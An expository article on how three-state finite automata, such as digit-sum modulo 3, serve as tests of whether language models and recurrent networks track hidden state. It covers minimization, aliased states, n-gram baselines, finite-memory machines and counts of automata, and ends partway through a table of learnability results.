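# Small finite automata as tests of hidden memory in sequence models

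## Finite automata, states and memory

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a mathematical model of a machine with a small, fixed memory. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and after each symbol it is in one of finitely many states. The current state is its only memory of earlier symbols, and together with the next symbol it determines the next state. Each state is labeled accept or reject, and the label of the final state determines whether the machine accepts the string. Combination locks work roughly this way, and programmers use the same idea to search text and parse code.

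Researchers also use these machines to study neural networks. A sequence model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, takes in a string and predicts what comes next. It may predict well because it keeps track of the state that the string has led to, or because the last few symbols resemble sequences it has seen before. These two explanations are hard to tell apart with ordinary text, since nobody can write down the exact state after every word. But a researcher who tests a model on strings from a three-state automaton knows the correct state after every symbol and can compare the model's behaviour with it.

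### The machine and its five parts

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite alphabet Σ, a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol, a start state q₀, and a set F of accepting states. All other states are rejecting. Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) gives nearly the same definition. It describes the automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard. Someone types in a question and presses a button to mark its end, and a light shows yes or no.

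One example is a machine that adds digits modulo 3, keeping only the remainder of the sum after division by 3. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) uses it to illustrate its tests of language models. The letters a, b and c stand for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and the states r0, r1 and r2 stand for the three possible remainders. The machine accepts when the remainder is 0.

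| State | Verdict | next state on a | next state on b | next state on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r0 (start) | accept | r0 | r1 | r2 |
| r1 | reject | r1 | r2 | r0 |
| r2 | reject | r2 | r0 | r1 |

On the string bbcac, the machine starts in r0. The first b moves it to r1 and the second b to r2. The c adds 2 to a remainder of 2, which makes 4, so the machine goes to r1. The a leaves it there. The last c moves it to r0, and it accepts. The digits add up to 6, but at each step the machine stores only one of three remainders, not the total, the number of letters it has read or their order.

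The transition function extends from symbols to strings by repeated application: δ(q, xσ) = δ(δ(q, x), σ) for a string x and a symbol σ. It follows that δ(q, xy) = δ(δ(q, x), y) for any strings x and y. After the machine has read x, therefore, x can affect how the machine processes y only through the state it led to.

### A state as a class of histories

Many strings take the modulo-3 automaton to the same state. For example, b, cc and bcb all lead to r1. If the same continuation is added to all three, the automaton either accepts all the resulting strings or rejects them all.

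This suggests a definition of "same state" that does not mention a machine. Let L be the language, meaning the set of accepted strings. Two strings x and y are equivalent if, for every continuation z, xz is in L exactly when yz is in L. Because z can be empty, equivalent strings are either both accepted or both rejected. A single continuation proves that two strings are not equivalent if it leads to acceptance after one and rejection after the other. Such a continuation is called a distinguishing suffix. The strings b and c are both rejected, but the suffix c distinguishes them, because bc adds up to 3 and cc to 4.

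By the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a language has a DFA if and only if its strings fall into finitely many of these equivalence classes, and the number of classes is the smallest number of states a DFA needs to recognize the language. Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, adds the corollary that matters most for testing, which is that the smallest DFA is unique and each of its states corresponds to one class. This DFA is called the minimal automaton, and its number of states is the language's state count.

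To prove this, first suppose that some DFA with r states recognizes L. If two strings lead to the same state, then any continuation leaves them both accepted or both rejected, so there are at most r classes. Now suppose that there are finitely many classes. We can build a DFA whose states are the classes. Its start state is the class of the empty string, and its accepting states are the classes whose members lie in L. On reading σ, it moves from the class of x to the class of xσ. This rule is well defined because if x and y are equivalent, then so are xσ and yσ, since following xσ with z gives the same string as following x with σz.

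The theorem also shows that a machine with finite memory cannot count without limit. Rabin and Scott's example is the set of strings with some number of 0s, then a 1, then the same number of 0s. Adding a 1 and five 0s to a starting run of 0s gives a string in the set only if the run has five 0s. The same holds for every other number, so each starting run is in a class of its own. There are therefore infinitely many classes, and no DFA recognizes the set.

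Myhill's own version is stricter, because it treats strings x and y as equivalent only if they are interchangeable whatever text comes before and after them. It therefore groups strings by their effect on every state of the machine, not only on the start state. This can produce many more classes, up to a limit that Rabin and Scott put at r to the power r for a machine with r states, or 27 for three states. They preferred Nerode's one-sided version because it leads directly to the machine with the fewest states.

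### Merging states that make no difference

A machine may have more states than its language needs. Suppose that a programmer who writes the modulo-3 automaton adds a separate state s for "nothing read yet":

| State | Verdict | next state on a | next state on b | next state on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (start) | accept | r0 | r1 | r2 |
| r0 | accept | r0 | r1 | r2 |
| r1 | reject | r1 | r2 | r0 |
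| r2 | reject | r2 | r0 | r1 |

The machine is correct, and s records something that r0 does not. But s and r0 have the same verdict and the same row of next states, so any given continuation leads to the same verdict from both. Merging them gives back the three-state machine.

Equivalent states with identical rows are easy to spot, but the general procedure also finds those whose rows differ. It removes any states that no string reaches and groups the rest by verdict, which here gives {s, r0} and {r1, r2}. It then splits a group whenever some symbol sends two of its members into different groups. The symbol c sends r1 to r0, which is in the accepting group, and r2 to r1, which is in the rejecting group, so the procedure separates r1 from r2. No symbol separates s from r0. When no further split is possible, each remaining group becomes one state of the minimal automaton.

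The number of states needed depends on which states are accepting as well as on the transitions. If all three remainders were accepting, the transitions would stay the same, but every string would be in the language and one state would be enough. Anyone who builds a test from a transition table therefore has to minimize the machine before saying how much memory the task needs.

The minimal automaton shows which distinctions a device must make to answer correctly if it reads symbols in order and keeps no copy of them. If such a device were in the same internal state after b as after c, it would give the same answer for bc as for cc, and one of those answers would be wrong. The device may or may not distinguish s from r0, since its answers will be the same either way.

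### Sequence models and n-gram models

A sequence model gives a probability to each possible next token, given the tokens so far. A token is the unit in which the model reads text, which is a word or part of a word in ordinary language and a single letter or verdict in most automaton tests. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) define a generative model this way in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, as a function from strings to probability distributions. The definition does not specify the model's internal workings.

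The simplest kind is the n-gram model, which looks only at the last n−1 tokens. It finds the places where the same n−1 tokens have occurred before and predicts what most often followed them. The earlier occurrences can come from a large body of text or, as in the experiments of Gupta and colleagues, from the very string that the model has to continue. In one of their examples the rule is that the letters so far contain an even number of a's, and a verdict follows each letter, 1 for accept and 0 for reject:

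a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a

The next token should be `1`, since the last letter is the sixth `a`. A 2-gram model uses only that `a`. Earlier in the string, `a` is followed by `0` three times and by `1` twice, so the model wrongly predicts `0`. A 3-gram model uses `0a`, which appears twice earlier and is followed by `1` both times, so it correctly predicts `1`. When a long context has no earlier match, the n-gram models of Gupta and colleagues fall back on a shorter one.

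A longer window does not always help. The modulo-3 automaton accepts a string made of b, twenty a's and a final c, but rejects it if the first symbol is c instead of b. An n-gram model whose window is shorter than the run of a's receives the same tokens at the end of both strings, so it must make the same prediction for both and get one wrong. Since the run can be any length, some pair of strings like this exists for every fixed n. Including the automaton's verdicts in the strings does not help, because they are all 0 along the run in both.

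Recurrent neural networks are closer in form to an automaton. Such a network holds a list of numbers, its activations, and computes new activations from the old ones and the next symbol. Marzouk defines both kinds of machine by a set of possible states, an initial state, a transition function and an output function. The machine is a DFA if the set of states is finite and the outputs are 0 and 1, and a recurrent network if the states are lists of real numbers. The network can thus have slightly different activations after b and after cc, even though the automaton is in r1 both times, so researchers have to measure whether such activations group by state.

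Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, have no single running state of this kind. At each position a transformer computes activations from those at earlier positions, so it can still draw on the earlier tokens and could in principle add up the digits again each time. However, Rabin and Scott found that a two-way finite automaton, which can move back and forth along its input, recognizes no language that an ordinary one-way automaton cannot. A transformer is not a two-way automaton, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model with access to the whole input must be doing something that a small running memory could not.

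### Three places where memory can sit

"Memory" can refer to three things in these experiments, and they are often confused. One is the automaton's state, which is defined by the task. After bbcac, the remainder is 0 whether or not any model has read the string.

A network's activations may encode the remainder, encode it only for short strings, or encode something else that happens to give the right answer most of the time.

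The third place is text that the model has written. A language model that works through bbcac step by step can write down "remainder 2" after the second letter, and from then on the remainder is part of its input. Gupta and colleagues test models with one prompt that asks for an immediate answer and another that asks the model to think step by step first. A correct answer after written working shows that the model can carry out the procedure with notes, but it is weak evidence about what the activations would have carried without them.

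Verdicts in the prompt also provide a partial record of the automaton's state. In the modulo-3 task, a 1 means the automaton is in r0, while a 0 means only that it is in r1 or r2.

### From sealed machines to language models

Defining states by what an outsider could observe goes back to Edward F. Moore, who in 1956 analysed experiments on machines that the experimenter cannot open. The experimenter chooses the inputs, watches the outputs and tries to infer the state. Rabin and Scott describe their approach as close to Moore's, but with the outputs limited to yes and no.

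John Myhill taught a seminar on automata at Berkeley in the spring of 1957 and published notes later that year. Salomaa, who attended as a student, quotes the opening of the notes in *Myhill, Church and Others*. It gives combination locks, cash registers and digital computers as examples. Myhill thought the idealized automaton fitted locks and cash registers fairly well and computers less well. His definition of an automaton left out the accepting states, so that one transition table could serve for several languages. The one-sided equivalence comes from Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958), which used a somewhat more complicated notion of an automaton. Rabin and Scott simplified his theorem a year later.

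In the late 1980s, researchers began using small automata to test neural networks. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, trained a type of recurrent network that Jeffrey Elman had just introduced to predict the next symbol in strings from a finite-state grammar. The network could become a perfect recognizer for the grammar. When the researchers clustered its activations, they found that the activations carried information about the whole path through the automaton, as far as it mattered for prediction.

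The standard grammar in this line of work was one the psychologist Arthur Reber had devised to study human learning. It requires some memory because an S may follow a T only if the symbol before the T was a B, as Willamette University's course page *Reber Grammar* explains. A 3-gram model could handle that, but harder cases require the network to retain a symbol across a long stretch of other material. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989), in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, reported that their network could do so even when the early symbol only subtly affected the statistics of the material in between. However, according to Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019), in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, later work established that simple recurrent networks cannot handle long-term dependencies, because recent input overwrites the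 old. Their study instead used long short-term memory networks, a recurrent design that holds information for longer, and extracted automata from the activations.

Recent work applies the same idea to transformers. Vafa and colleagues trained theirs on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, where the automaton is the street map, with 4,580 intersections. In 2025, Gupta and colleagues used automata with only three states. They put example strings from each automaton into the prompts of existing language models and compared the models with n-gram predictors. They drew the automata at random because a rule as familiar as addition modulo 3 may well have appeared in a model's training text, and the model could then recognize it without working anything out from the examples.

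### Why an automaton suits measurement

Most tests of language models have a known right answer but no agreed account of the right intermediate steps. A DFA's transition table supplies both for strings of any length, with very little computation. For example, a few lines of code can label every position in all 59,049 ten-letter strings over a, b and c with the DFA's state and whether it accepts the string up to that point.

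The examiner can also choose histories to test a specific question. The strings b and cc lead to the same state, so a model that tracks the state should treat them alike from then on, even though they look different. The strings b and c have the same length and verdict but lead to different states, and the table shows which suffix should reveal the difference. Vafa and colleagues base their two measures, compression and distinction, on these two kinds of pairs.

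Testing finitely many strings is enough to determine whether two finite automata accept the same language. Rabin and Scott proved that if two automata accept different languages, they disagree on some string shorter than the product of their numbers of states. Two three-state automata that differ therefore disagree on some string of at most eight symbols. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which need not behave like any three-state automaton. A network may be correct on every string of up to eight symbols and still make errors on strings of eighty.

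A model's verdicts alone are poor evidence that it tracks the automaton's state. On long random strings over a, b and c, the modulo-3 automaton rejects about two-thirds of the time, so a predictor that always answers "reject" will be right that often with no memory. A model that recognizes remainder 0 but confuses r1 with r2 also gives the correct verdict on the current string, and its mistake shows only when the next symbol is b or c.

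## Why hidden memory begins at three states

In the modulo-3 task, the automaton may be in either r1 or r2 when the verdict is 0. Gupta and colleagues argue that a two-state automaton has no such hidden state, because it has no more states than there are verdicts. They therefore chose three-state automata for their tests as the simplest nontrivial case.

The argument is correct for the transducer task, in which the model receives a verdict after every earlier letter, but not for the sequence completion task, in which it receives no verdicts along the way. Even in the transducer task, some three-state automata require only the last few tokens.

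### Two states and two verdicts

In a minimal automaton with two states, one state accepts and the other rejects. If both accepted or both rejected, every string would get the same verdict and one state would be enough. The last verdict therefore identifies the current state. Since the current state and the next symbol determine the next state, the last verdict and the next symbol determine the next verdict.

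In the transducer task, the last two tokens of the prompt are the previous verdict and the latest letter, and a 3-gram model predicts the next token from these two. For the rule "an even number of a's" over the letters a, b and c, it needs six entries. The next verdict is 1 after `0a` and 0 after `1a`, and b or c leaves the verdict unchanged. These entries contain the automaton's whole transition function, so a predictor that has them will be right at every position after the first verdict, however long the string is.

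Here the prompt carries the parity from one letter to the next. Marzouk describes extending a machine with a tape that stores either the state or the output after each prefix. A tape of states is at least as informative as a tape of outputs, because applying the output function to each state gives the corresponding output. The conversion also works in reverse for a minimal two-state automaton, though not for the modulo-3 automaton, so only the two-state automaton's outputs are a complete record of its states.

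### A third state

With three states and two verdicts, at least two states, p and q, share a verdict. In a minimal automaton the third state, r, has the other verdict, since three states with the same verdict would collapse into one. Different states of a minimal automaton that give the same output, like p and q, are called aliased states.

Even when two states p and q of a minimal automaton look the same at the moment, they are not interchangeable, because some suffix gives different results from p and from q. A predictor that treats them as one state will get that suffix wrong after some histories.

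In a three-state automaton, a suffix of one symbol is always enough to separate p from q. Suppose no single symbol did. Each symbol would then take both states to r or both to states in {p, q}. If they reached the same state, they would behave identically from then on. If they reached different states, these would be p and q again, and the same reasoning would apply to the next symbol. No suffix of any length could then separate p from q, which contradicts minimality.

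Three-state automata are convenient for testing because a model's error about the hidden state can show in its next verdict, if the examiner chooses the right letter, such as b or c in the modulo-3 task.

### How long a distinguishing suffix can be

Larger automata may require longer suffixes. The limit on suffix length comes from counting the steps of the procedure that minimizes an automaton by splitting groups of states.

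Two states are i-equivalent if no suffix of at most i symbols separates them. Bassino, David and Nicaud (2009), in *On the Average Complexity of Moore's State Minimization Algorithm*, list the properties that matter here:

- Two states are (i+1)-equivalent exactly when they are i-equivalent and every symbol takes them to states that are i-equivalent.
- If one step changes nothing, no later step will change anything either, because each grouping depends only on the one before it.

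In a minimal automaton with n ≥ 2 states, 0-equivalence sorts the states by verdict into two groups. Each further step either splits at least one group or ends the process, so there are at least i+2 groups after i steps for as long as the splitting continues. There can never be more than n groups, so the last split comes at step n−2 at the latest. Any two states therefore have a distinguishing suffix of at most n−2 symbols.

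Some automata reach this limit. One accepts every string with at least n−1 a's, and its states count the a's so far, stopping at n−1. To separate "no a yet" from "one a", a tester must add n−2 a's, which brings the first count to n−2 and the second to n−1, so the automaton accepts only from the second state. With any shorter suffix, it rejects from both. The tester therefore needs a suffix of two symbols when the automaton has four states, and eight symbols when it has ten.

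*Minimization of automata* (Berstel, Boasson and colleagues, 2010) uses the term "slow" for automata that reach the limit. Slow automata are unusual. Bassino and colleagues proved that for automata drawn uniformly at random, the average number of splitting steps grows no faster than log n. A large random automaton therefore usually has much shorter distinguishing suffixes than the n−2 bound allows.

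The same count improves on Rabin and Scott's limit for comparing two automata. Two three-state automata placed side by side form one table with six states. If they accept different languages, their start states are not equivalent, so some string of at most 6−2 = 4 symbols separates them. Rabin and Scott's limit, which comes from the product of the two state counts, is eight symbols.

### More than two outputs

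An automaton can also give each state one of several labels instead of just accept or reject. If its n states use k different labels, the splitting starts with k groups instead of two, and a distinguishing suffix needs at most n−k symbols.

With k labels, some states must share a label, or alias, once there are k+1 states. Aliasing is possible as soon as there are three states, however many labels are available, because two states may have one label while the third has another. It is impossible in a minimal automaton with two states, because two states with the same label would have been merged. With only two labels, three is therefore both the smallest number of states at which aliasing is possible and the smallest at which it is unavoidable.

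If the modulo-3 automaton output the remainder itself, each of its three states would have its own label and nothing would be hidden, even though the transitions and the number of states would be the same. The number of states alone therefore does not determine whether a task involves a hidden state.

### What the model is shown

The threshold also depends on how often the model receives an output and what that output is. Some tasks have a dead state, which the automaton enters after an illegal symbol and can never leave. The table's state counts include it.

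| What the model sees | Fewest states at which two can look alike | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a verdict after every symbol | 3 | digit sum modulo 3 |
| a verdict only at the end | 2 | an even number of a's |
| the set of legal next symbols at every step | 4, including the dead state | b is legal only when the number of a's since the last b is 2, 5, 8 and so on |
| only the symbols of legal strings | 3, including the dead state | b may occur at most once |

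**A verdict only at the end.** For the parity rule, compare an a followed by twenty b's with a string of twenty-one b's. Their last twenty letters are the same, but the automaton rejects the first string and accepts the second. Longer runs of b's give such a pair for any window, so two states already call for memory. (Parity is also hard for transformers for other reasons, which have to do with their architecture.)

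Some two-state automata, such as the one for "ends in a", depend only on the last letter. In a two-state automaton, each letter either sends both states to the same state, leaves both unchanged, or swaps them. If every letter sends both states to the same state, the last letter determines the verdict. If any letter leaves them unchanged or swaps them, a run of that letter keeps the two states distinct however long it is, so no fixed window of recent letters is always enough to determine the verdict.

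In the sequence completion task, Gupta and colleagues give the model 30 accepted strings of ten letters each, then a five-letter prefix that it must complete with one to five letters so that the automaton accepts the whole string. An accepted ten-letter string provides no direct information about the intermediate states, so even a two-state parity automaton would have a hidden state here. Gupta and colleagues recognize that this task gives the model less information, but they explain their choice of three states only once, before they introduce either task.

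They also point out that a model doesn't need to know the current state if the automaton has a suitable reset, meaning a string that leads to one particular state from every state. For example, if the rule is "ends in aa", adding aa completes any prefix. The modulo-3 automaton has no resets, because each letter takes the three remainders to three different remainders. Parity has none either, and a completion that works after an even number of a's always fails after an odd number.

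Vafa and colleagues study automata in which every state accepts except a dead state. A record of legal moves in a game has this form. Every prefix of a legal string is also legal, so verdicts after each symbol would all be "accept" and carry no information. The set of symbols that may come next can differ from state to state, so it can serve as the state's output.

With two live states and the dead state, n is 3, so a distinguishing suffix of one symbol exists. That symbol is legal in one live state and illegal in the other, so the set of legal symbols identifies the state. With three live states, the set of legal symbols may not identify the state. In the table's example, the automaton counts a's modulo 3, resetting to zero after each b, and b is legal only at a count of 2. Counts 0 and 1 have the same set of legal symbols, since only a is legal at either. The suffix ab distinguishes them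 because it is legal from 1 but not from 0.

In a game that Vafa and colleagues call cumulative Connect-4, players drop disks into seven columns until the board is full, and a column is legal as long as it has room. They show two boards with the same legal moves. The shortest continuation that is legal on one board but not the other has four moves, while about 8.8 × 10²⁷ continuations of 29 moves do not distinguish the boards. They also prove that a model has recovered the automaton if it identifies exactly the legal next symbols after every legal string. Being almost always right, however, is no evidence that a model has almost recovered the automaton, because on a board 1,000 rows high, a model that ignores the position and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of states.

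In practice, such training records give a model only the symbol that came next, not the whole set of legal symbols. The model has to infer that set from the preceding symbols, so two live states can be enough to require memory. For example, if b may occur at most once, the model's prediction after a long run of a's must depend on whether a b came before the run.

### Letters that merge, reveal or keep

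In the transducer task, then, a minimal automaton needs at least three states for the last verdict to leave its state open. But the model can also look at earlier letters and verdicts, and these may settle the matter. Take the rule "ends in aa" over the letters a and b:

| State | Verdict | next state on a | next state on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start): no a at the end | reject | s1 | s0 |
| s1: exactly one a at the end | reject | s2 | s0 |
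| s2: two or more a's at the end | accept | s2 | s0 |

After a 0, the automaton may be in either of the aliased states, s0 and s1. Except at the start of the string, the letter just before that 0 is an a if the state is s1 and a b if it is s0. So a model can predict every verdict from the last two letters, even though the automaton has three states and a minimal table.

Whether a window is enough depends on what each letter does to the aliased pair p and q. There are nine possible pairs of destinations, and they fall into three groups:

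- In three of them the letter *merges* the states, by taking both to the same place. It no longer matters which one the automaton was in.
- In four of them the letter *reveals* the state, by taking one to r and the other to p or q. The next verdict shows which it was.
- In the remaining two the letter *keeps* the pair ambiguous. It leaves p and q where they are or swaps them, so the verdict is the same in both cases and the automaton is still in one of two states.

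At least one letter must reveal, because the one-symbol distinguishing suffix is such a letter.

If no letter keeps the pair ambiguous, four tokens are enough to predict the next verdict: the previous verdict, the letter after it, the last verdict and the next letter. If the previous verdict was r's, the automaton was in r, and the letter after it determines the current state. If the previous verdict was the one that p and q share, that letter either sends both to the same state, which must be the current one, or sends them to states with different verdicts, in which case the last verdict identifies the current state. The current state is therefore always known, and together with the next letter it determines the next verdict. A predictor that uses four tokens is a 5-gram model.

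Counting modulo 3 can also be a case of this kind. An example is the digit-sum automaton without the letter a, which stands for the digit 0. On b, r1 goes to r2 and r2 goes to r0, so the verdict after b shows which of these two states the automaton was in. The verdict after c does too. After `0b0`, for example, the automaton must be in r2, because if it had been in r2 before the b, it would have reached r0 and the verdict would have been 1. After `1b0` it is in r1. So `0b0b` leads to 1 and `1b0b` leads to 0. A 4-gram model cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only `b0b` to predict the verdict, but a 5-gram model can.

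If some letter keeps the pair ambiguous, no window is long enough. Take one string that leads to p and another that leads to q, and add m copies of that letter to both. After each copy, the two strings leave the automaton in different states of the pair, so it shows the same verdict for both. Then add a letter that reveals the state. The correct next verdicts differ although the last 2m+2 tokens are identical, and m can be as large as we like. Runs of a's defeat every n-gram model in the full modulo-3 task in this way.

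Adding a single letter can turn an easy task into one that requires memory over an unbounded distance. If we add a letter c to "ends in aa" and have the automaton ignore it, the automaton still has three states. But it now accepts acccca and rejects bcccca, so a predictor has to remember the first letter through any number of c's. The letter b resets the automaton, so having a reset does not guarantee that a fixed window is enough.

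| Rule | merges | reveals | keeps | shortest sufficient n-gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ends in aa, letters a and b | b | a | none | 4-gram |
| digit sum modulo 3, letters b and c | none | b, c | none | 5-gram |
| digit sum modulo 3, letters a, b and c | none | b, c | a | no n-gram suffices |
| ends in aa after deleting every c | b | a | c | no n-gram suffices |

Gupta and colleagues write that n-gram models cannot solve arbitrary DFA problems, whatever the value of n. This holds for three-state automata as a class, but n-gram models can solve many individual ones. If a model does well on a sample of three-state automata, much of its score may come from those that a 5-gram model could solve.

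A short window may usually be enough, even when no window is always enough. If the three letters of the modulo-3 task are equally likely, the chance that five letters in a row are all a's is 1 in 243. Gupta and colleagues note that the last verdict and the next letter determine the new verdict in about five-ninths of cases. These are the strings that end in a, where the verdict does not change, and those that end in `1b` or `1c`, where it becomes 0. Random strings rarely contain long runs of the letter that keeps the ambiguity, so a test of memory must include such runs.

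A 5-gram model will also make mistakes on some automata that a complete 5-gram table would solve, because it cannot have seen an example of every context. With three letters, it might need up to 36 different four-token contexts, and the prompts of Gupta and colleagues contain only 29 verdicts.

### Finite-memory machines

Engineers designing switching circuits studied this question long before anyone tested language models. Kohavi and Jha (2009), in *Memory, definiteness, and information losslessness of finite automata*, give the classical definition. A machine is a finite-memory machine of order µ if µ is the smallest number such that the last µ input symbols and the corresponding µ outputs always determine the present state. "Finite" here refers to how far back an observer has to look, so the name is slightly misleading, since every finite automaton has a finite memory in the ordinary sense.

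By this definition, parity with a verdict after every letter has order 1, and so does "ends in aa". The modulo-3 automaton has order 2 without the letter a, but is not a finite-memory machine when a is included.

The test for a letter that keeps the pair ambiguous extends to any number of states. We draw an arrow from one pair of aliased states to another, possibly the same one, whenever a letter takes the two states of the first pair to the two states of the second. If the arrows form a loop, a string can go round it any number of times without settling the state, so no window is long enough. If there is no loop, every ambiguity ends after a limited number of steps. A three-state automaton has only one aliased pair, so the only possible loop is an arrow from that pair to itself, which represents a letter that keeps the pair ambiguous.

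Counting pairs of states also shows how long a window may have to be. Newborn (1968) reports in *Maximal Memory Binary Input-Binary Output Finite-Memory Sequential Machines* that Arthur Gill proved the order of a finite-memory machine with n states is at most n(n−1)/2, the number of ways to choose two states out of n.

To see why, suppose the last µ symbols and outputs are compatible with two different present states. The histories leading to those states must have been in different states at all µ+1 moments, because if they had ever shared a state, the same symbols would have kept them together. If µ+1 is larger than the number of pairs of different states, some pair occurs twice. Repeating the symbols between its two occurrences then keeps the present state ambiguous for as long as we like, which is impossible in a finite-memory machine.

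For three states the bound is 3, but the three-state automata above never have an order higher than 2 because their outputs are more restricted. In the classical machines, an output can depend on both the state and the symbol, so any two states may produce the same outputs for a while. In a DFA that gives a verdict after every symbol, only states with the same verdict can do this, and with three states there is just one such pair.

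Gill also showed that some machines reach his bound for every n, but his examples needed as many input symbols as there are pairs of states. In *On Finite-Memory Sequential Machines*, Kambayashi, Yajima and Ohbayashi (1970) showed that two input symbols and two outputs are enough for any n. So there is a ten-state machine with a two-letter alphabet whose state an observer can always work out from the last 45 symbols and outputs, but not always from the last 44. This machine has finite memory, but the window it requires is longer than the 30-letter prompt that Gupta and colleagues give their models.

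## The number of states as a measure of difficulty

Gupta and colleagues use the number of states as a simple metric of how difficult a language is, and equate it with working memory. They note in a footnote that other metrics exist and that they chose this one for its parsimony. It works well when a model has to discover an unknown automaton, but less well when the model already knows the rules. It also cannot explain why transformers have trouble with parity, which needs only two states.

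### What the number fixes

Every language that a DFA can recognize has a unique minimal automaton, so it can be assigned a single state count. *Asymptotic enumeration of Minimal Automata* (2011) treats this number as the language's space complexity, meaning the memory needed to recognize it. A device with n distinguishable states stores log₂ n bits. Parity therefore takes one bit, the modulo-3 rule about 1.58 bits, and a language with 1,024 states ten bits.

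These figures apply to a device that reads from left to right and keeps no copy of what it has read. Changing the direction can greatly change the number of states. An automaton for the rule "the tenth letter is an a" has 12 states: ten to count the letters so far, from zero to nine, and one each for "yes" and "no". Read backwards, the rule becomes "the tenth letter from the end is an a", and the automaton needs 1,024 states. Any of the last ten letters read may turn out to be the tenth from the end, so the state must record whether each of them was an a. *Lecture Notes on Automata, Languages, and Grammars* (2019) includes exercises on this effect and on a similar one that comes from joining two languages end to end.

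A transformer still has the earlier letters in its input. It could look ten places back when the string ends, without having stored ten bits along the way. So log₂ n is not a lower limit on memory for a transformer the way it is for a recurrent network.

### Counting the candidates

The number of states also determines how many automata a learner has to choose from. Gupta and colleagues count 78,786 three-state automata over three symbols, treating tables that differ only in the names of the states as the same automaton.

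A table for three states and three letters has nine entries, each with three possible values, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill it in. There are 2³ = 8 ways to assign the verdicts and three choices of start state. Multiplying these gives 472,392 possible automata.

Three states can be renamed in six ways, but dividing by six gives 78,732, which is slightly too low. Some tables stay the same under a renaming, so they have fewer than six versions. The standard correction, Burnside's lemma, is to count the tables that each renaming leaves unchanged and take the average over all six:

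- The renaming that changes nothing leaves all 472,392 tables as they were.
- Swapping the names p and q leaves a table unchanged only if r is the start state, p and q have the same verdict, and every letter treats them symmetrically. There are four ways to assign the verdicts. Each letter has to take r to r, and it can take p to any of the three states, which then settles where it takes q. That makes 3³ = 27 transition tables and 4 × 27 = 108 automata. There are three such swaps, which together contribute 324.
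- The two renamings that move all three names round in a circle always change the start state, so they contribute nothing.

The average is (472,392 + 324)/6 = 78,786. The same method gives 44,755,712 automata with four states, 568 times as many.

Many of these automata have more states than their languages need. In *Aspects of Enumeration and Generation with a String Automata Representation*, Almeida, Moreira and Reis (2009) generated every automaton whose states are all reachable from the start and checked which were minimal. The last two columns of the table give their counts for three letters, and the first column of counts comes from the averaging method.

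| States | All automata, up to renaming | All states reachable | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 256 | 224 | 112 |
| 3 | 78,786 | 63,720 | 41,928 |
| 4 | 44,755,712 | 34,049,024 | 26,617,614 |
| 5 | 40,699,982,750 | 29,277,744,000 | 25,184,560,134 |

Only 53% of the 78,786 automata need three states. Together with the 112 two-state languages and the two one-state languages (every string and no string), these give 42,042 different languages that a three-state table can recognize. Superfluous states are mainly a problem with small automata. Among automata whose states are all reachable, the share that are minimal rises from 50% at two states to 86% at five.

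The number of minimal automata grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) cites a lower bound of 2ⁿ · n^((k−1)n) for n ≥ 3 states and k letters. Almeida and colleagues' program took 0.7 seconds to go through the three-state automata over three letters, about eight minutes for four states, and seven and a half days for five.

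### Inferring an automaton and running one

The size of this search matters when a learner has to work out the automaton from examples. One of Gupta and colleagues' baselines does this by brute force. It tries every three-state automaton, discards those that contradict the prompt, and predicts the next verdict by a vote among the rest. For the sequence completion task, they use the brute-force result as an upper bound because they consider that the method requires too much computation for a fair comparison with a language model.

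With enough states, one prompt has too few examples to identify the language. A prompt in the transducer task contains 29 verdicts, so a given string of letters allows at most 2²⁹ sequences of verdicts, or about 537 million. That is more than the number of four-state languages, so a prompt could in principle identify one of them. But there are 25 billion five-state languages, so at least 97% of them must share their verdicts with another five-state language, whatever the letters are. No learner could tell these apart from one prompt, though it might still predict the next verdict if the remaining candidates agree on it.

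Running a known automaton takes one table look-up per letter, so the number of steps depends on the length of the string and not on the number of states. A larger table may still make the right entry harder to find.

When the rules of a finite automaton are known, adding states does not add steps to checking a string. This is not true of context-free grammars, which are more powerful rule systems in which phrases can nest inside phrases. Standard algorithms for checking a string against such a grammar take time proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell if a string belonged to the language of a given grammar. The models date from spring 2025 or earlier. Most did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them, including OpenAI's reasoning model o3, fell to nearly chance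 level on the larger grammars. The reasoning models even wrote less working as the problems became harder.

### Which properties predict learning

A network can also infer an automaton by adjusting its weights as it trains on many sample strings. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, measured which properties of an automaton make this difficult. They used probabilistic automata, in which each state has a probability for every next symbol and for ending the string, instead of being marked as accepting or rejecting. They generated 2,100 random automata with 2 to 16 states and 2 to 16 symbols, and drew 20,000 strings from each. They then trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers of different sizes on these strings.

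To score a network, they estimated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the automaton's distribution over strings and the network's, which is zero if the two are identical and grows as they differ more. They then used a linear regression to relate the divergence to several properties at once. Each coefficient in the table is the change in divergence when a property increases by one standard deviation, so a positive coefficient means that the property makes learning harder.

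| Property | Recurrent networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| rank | 4.10 | 2.99 |
| expected string length | 3.21 | 11.70 |
| number of states | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| number of symbols | 0.22 (not significant) | 2.10 |
| entropy of the automaton | −0.88 | −7.89 |
| number of activations in the network's vector | −0.63 | −2.76 |

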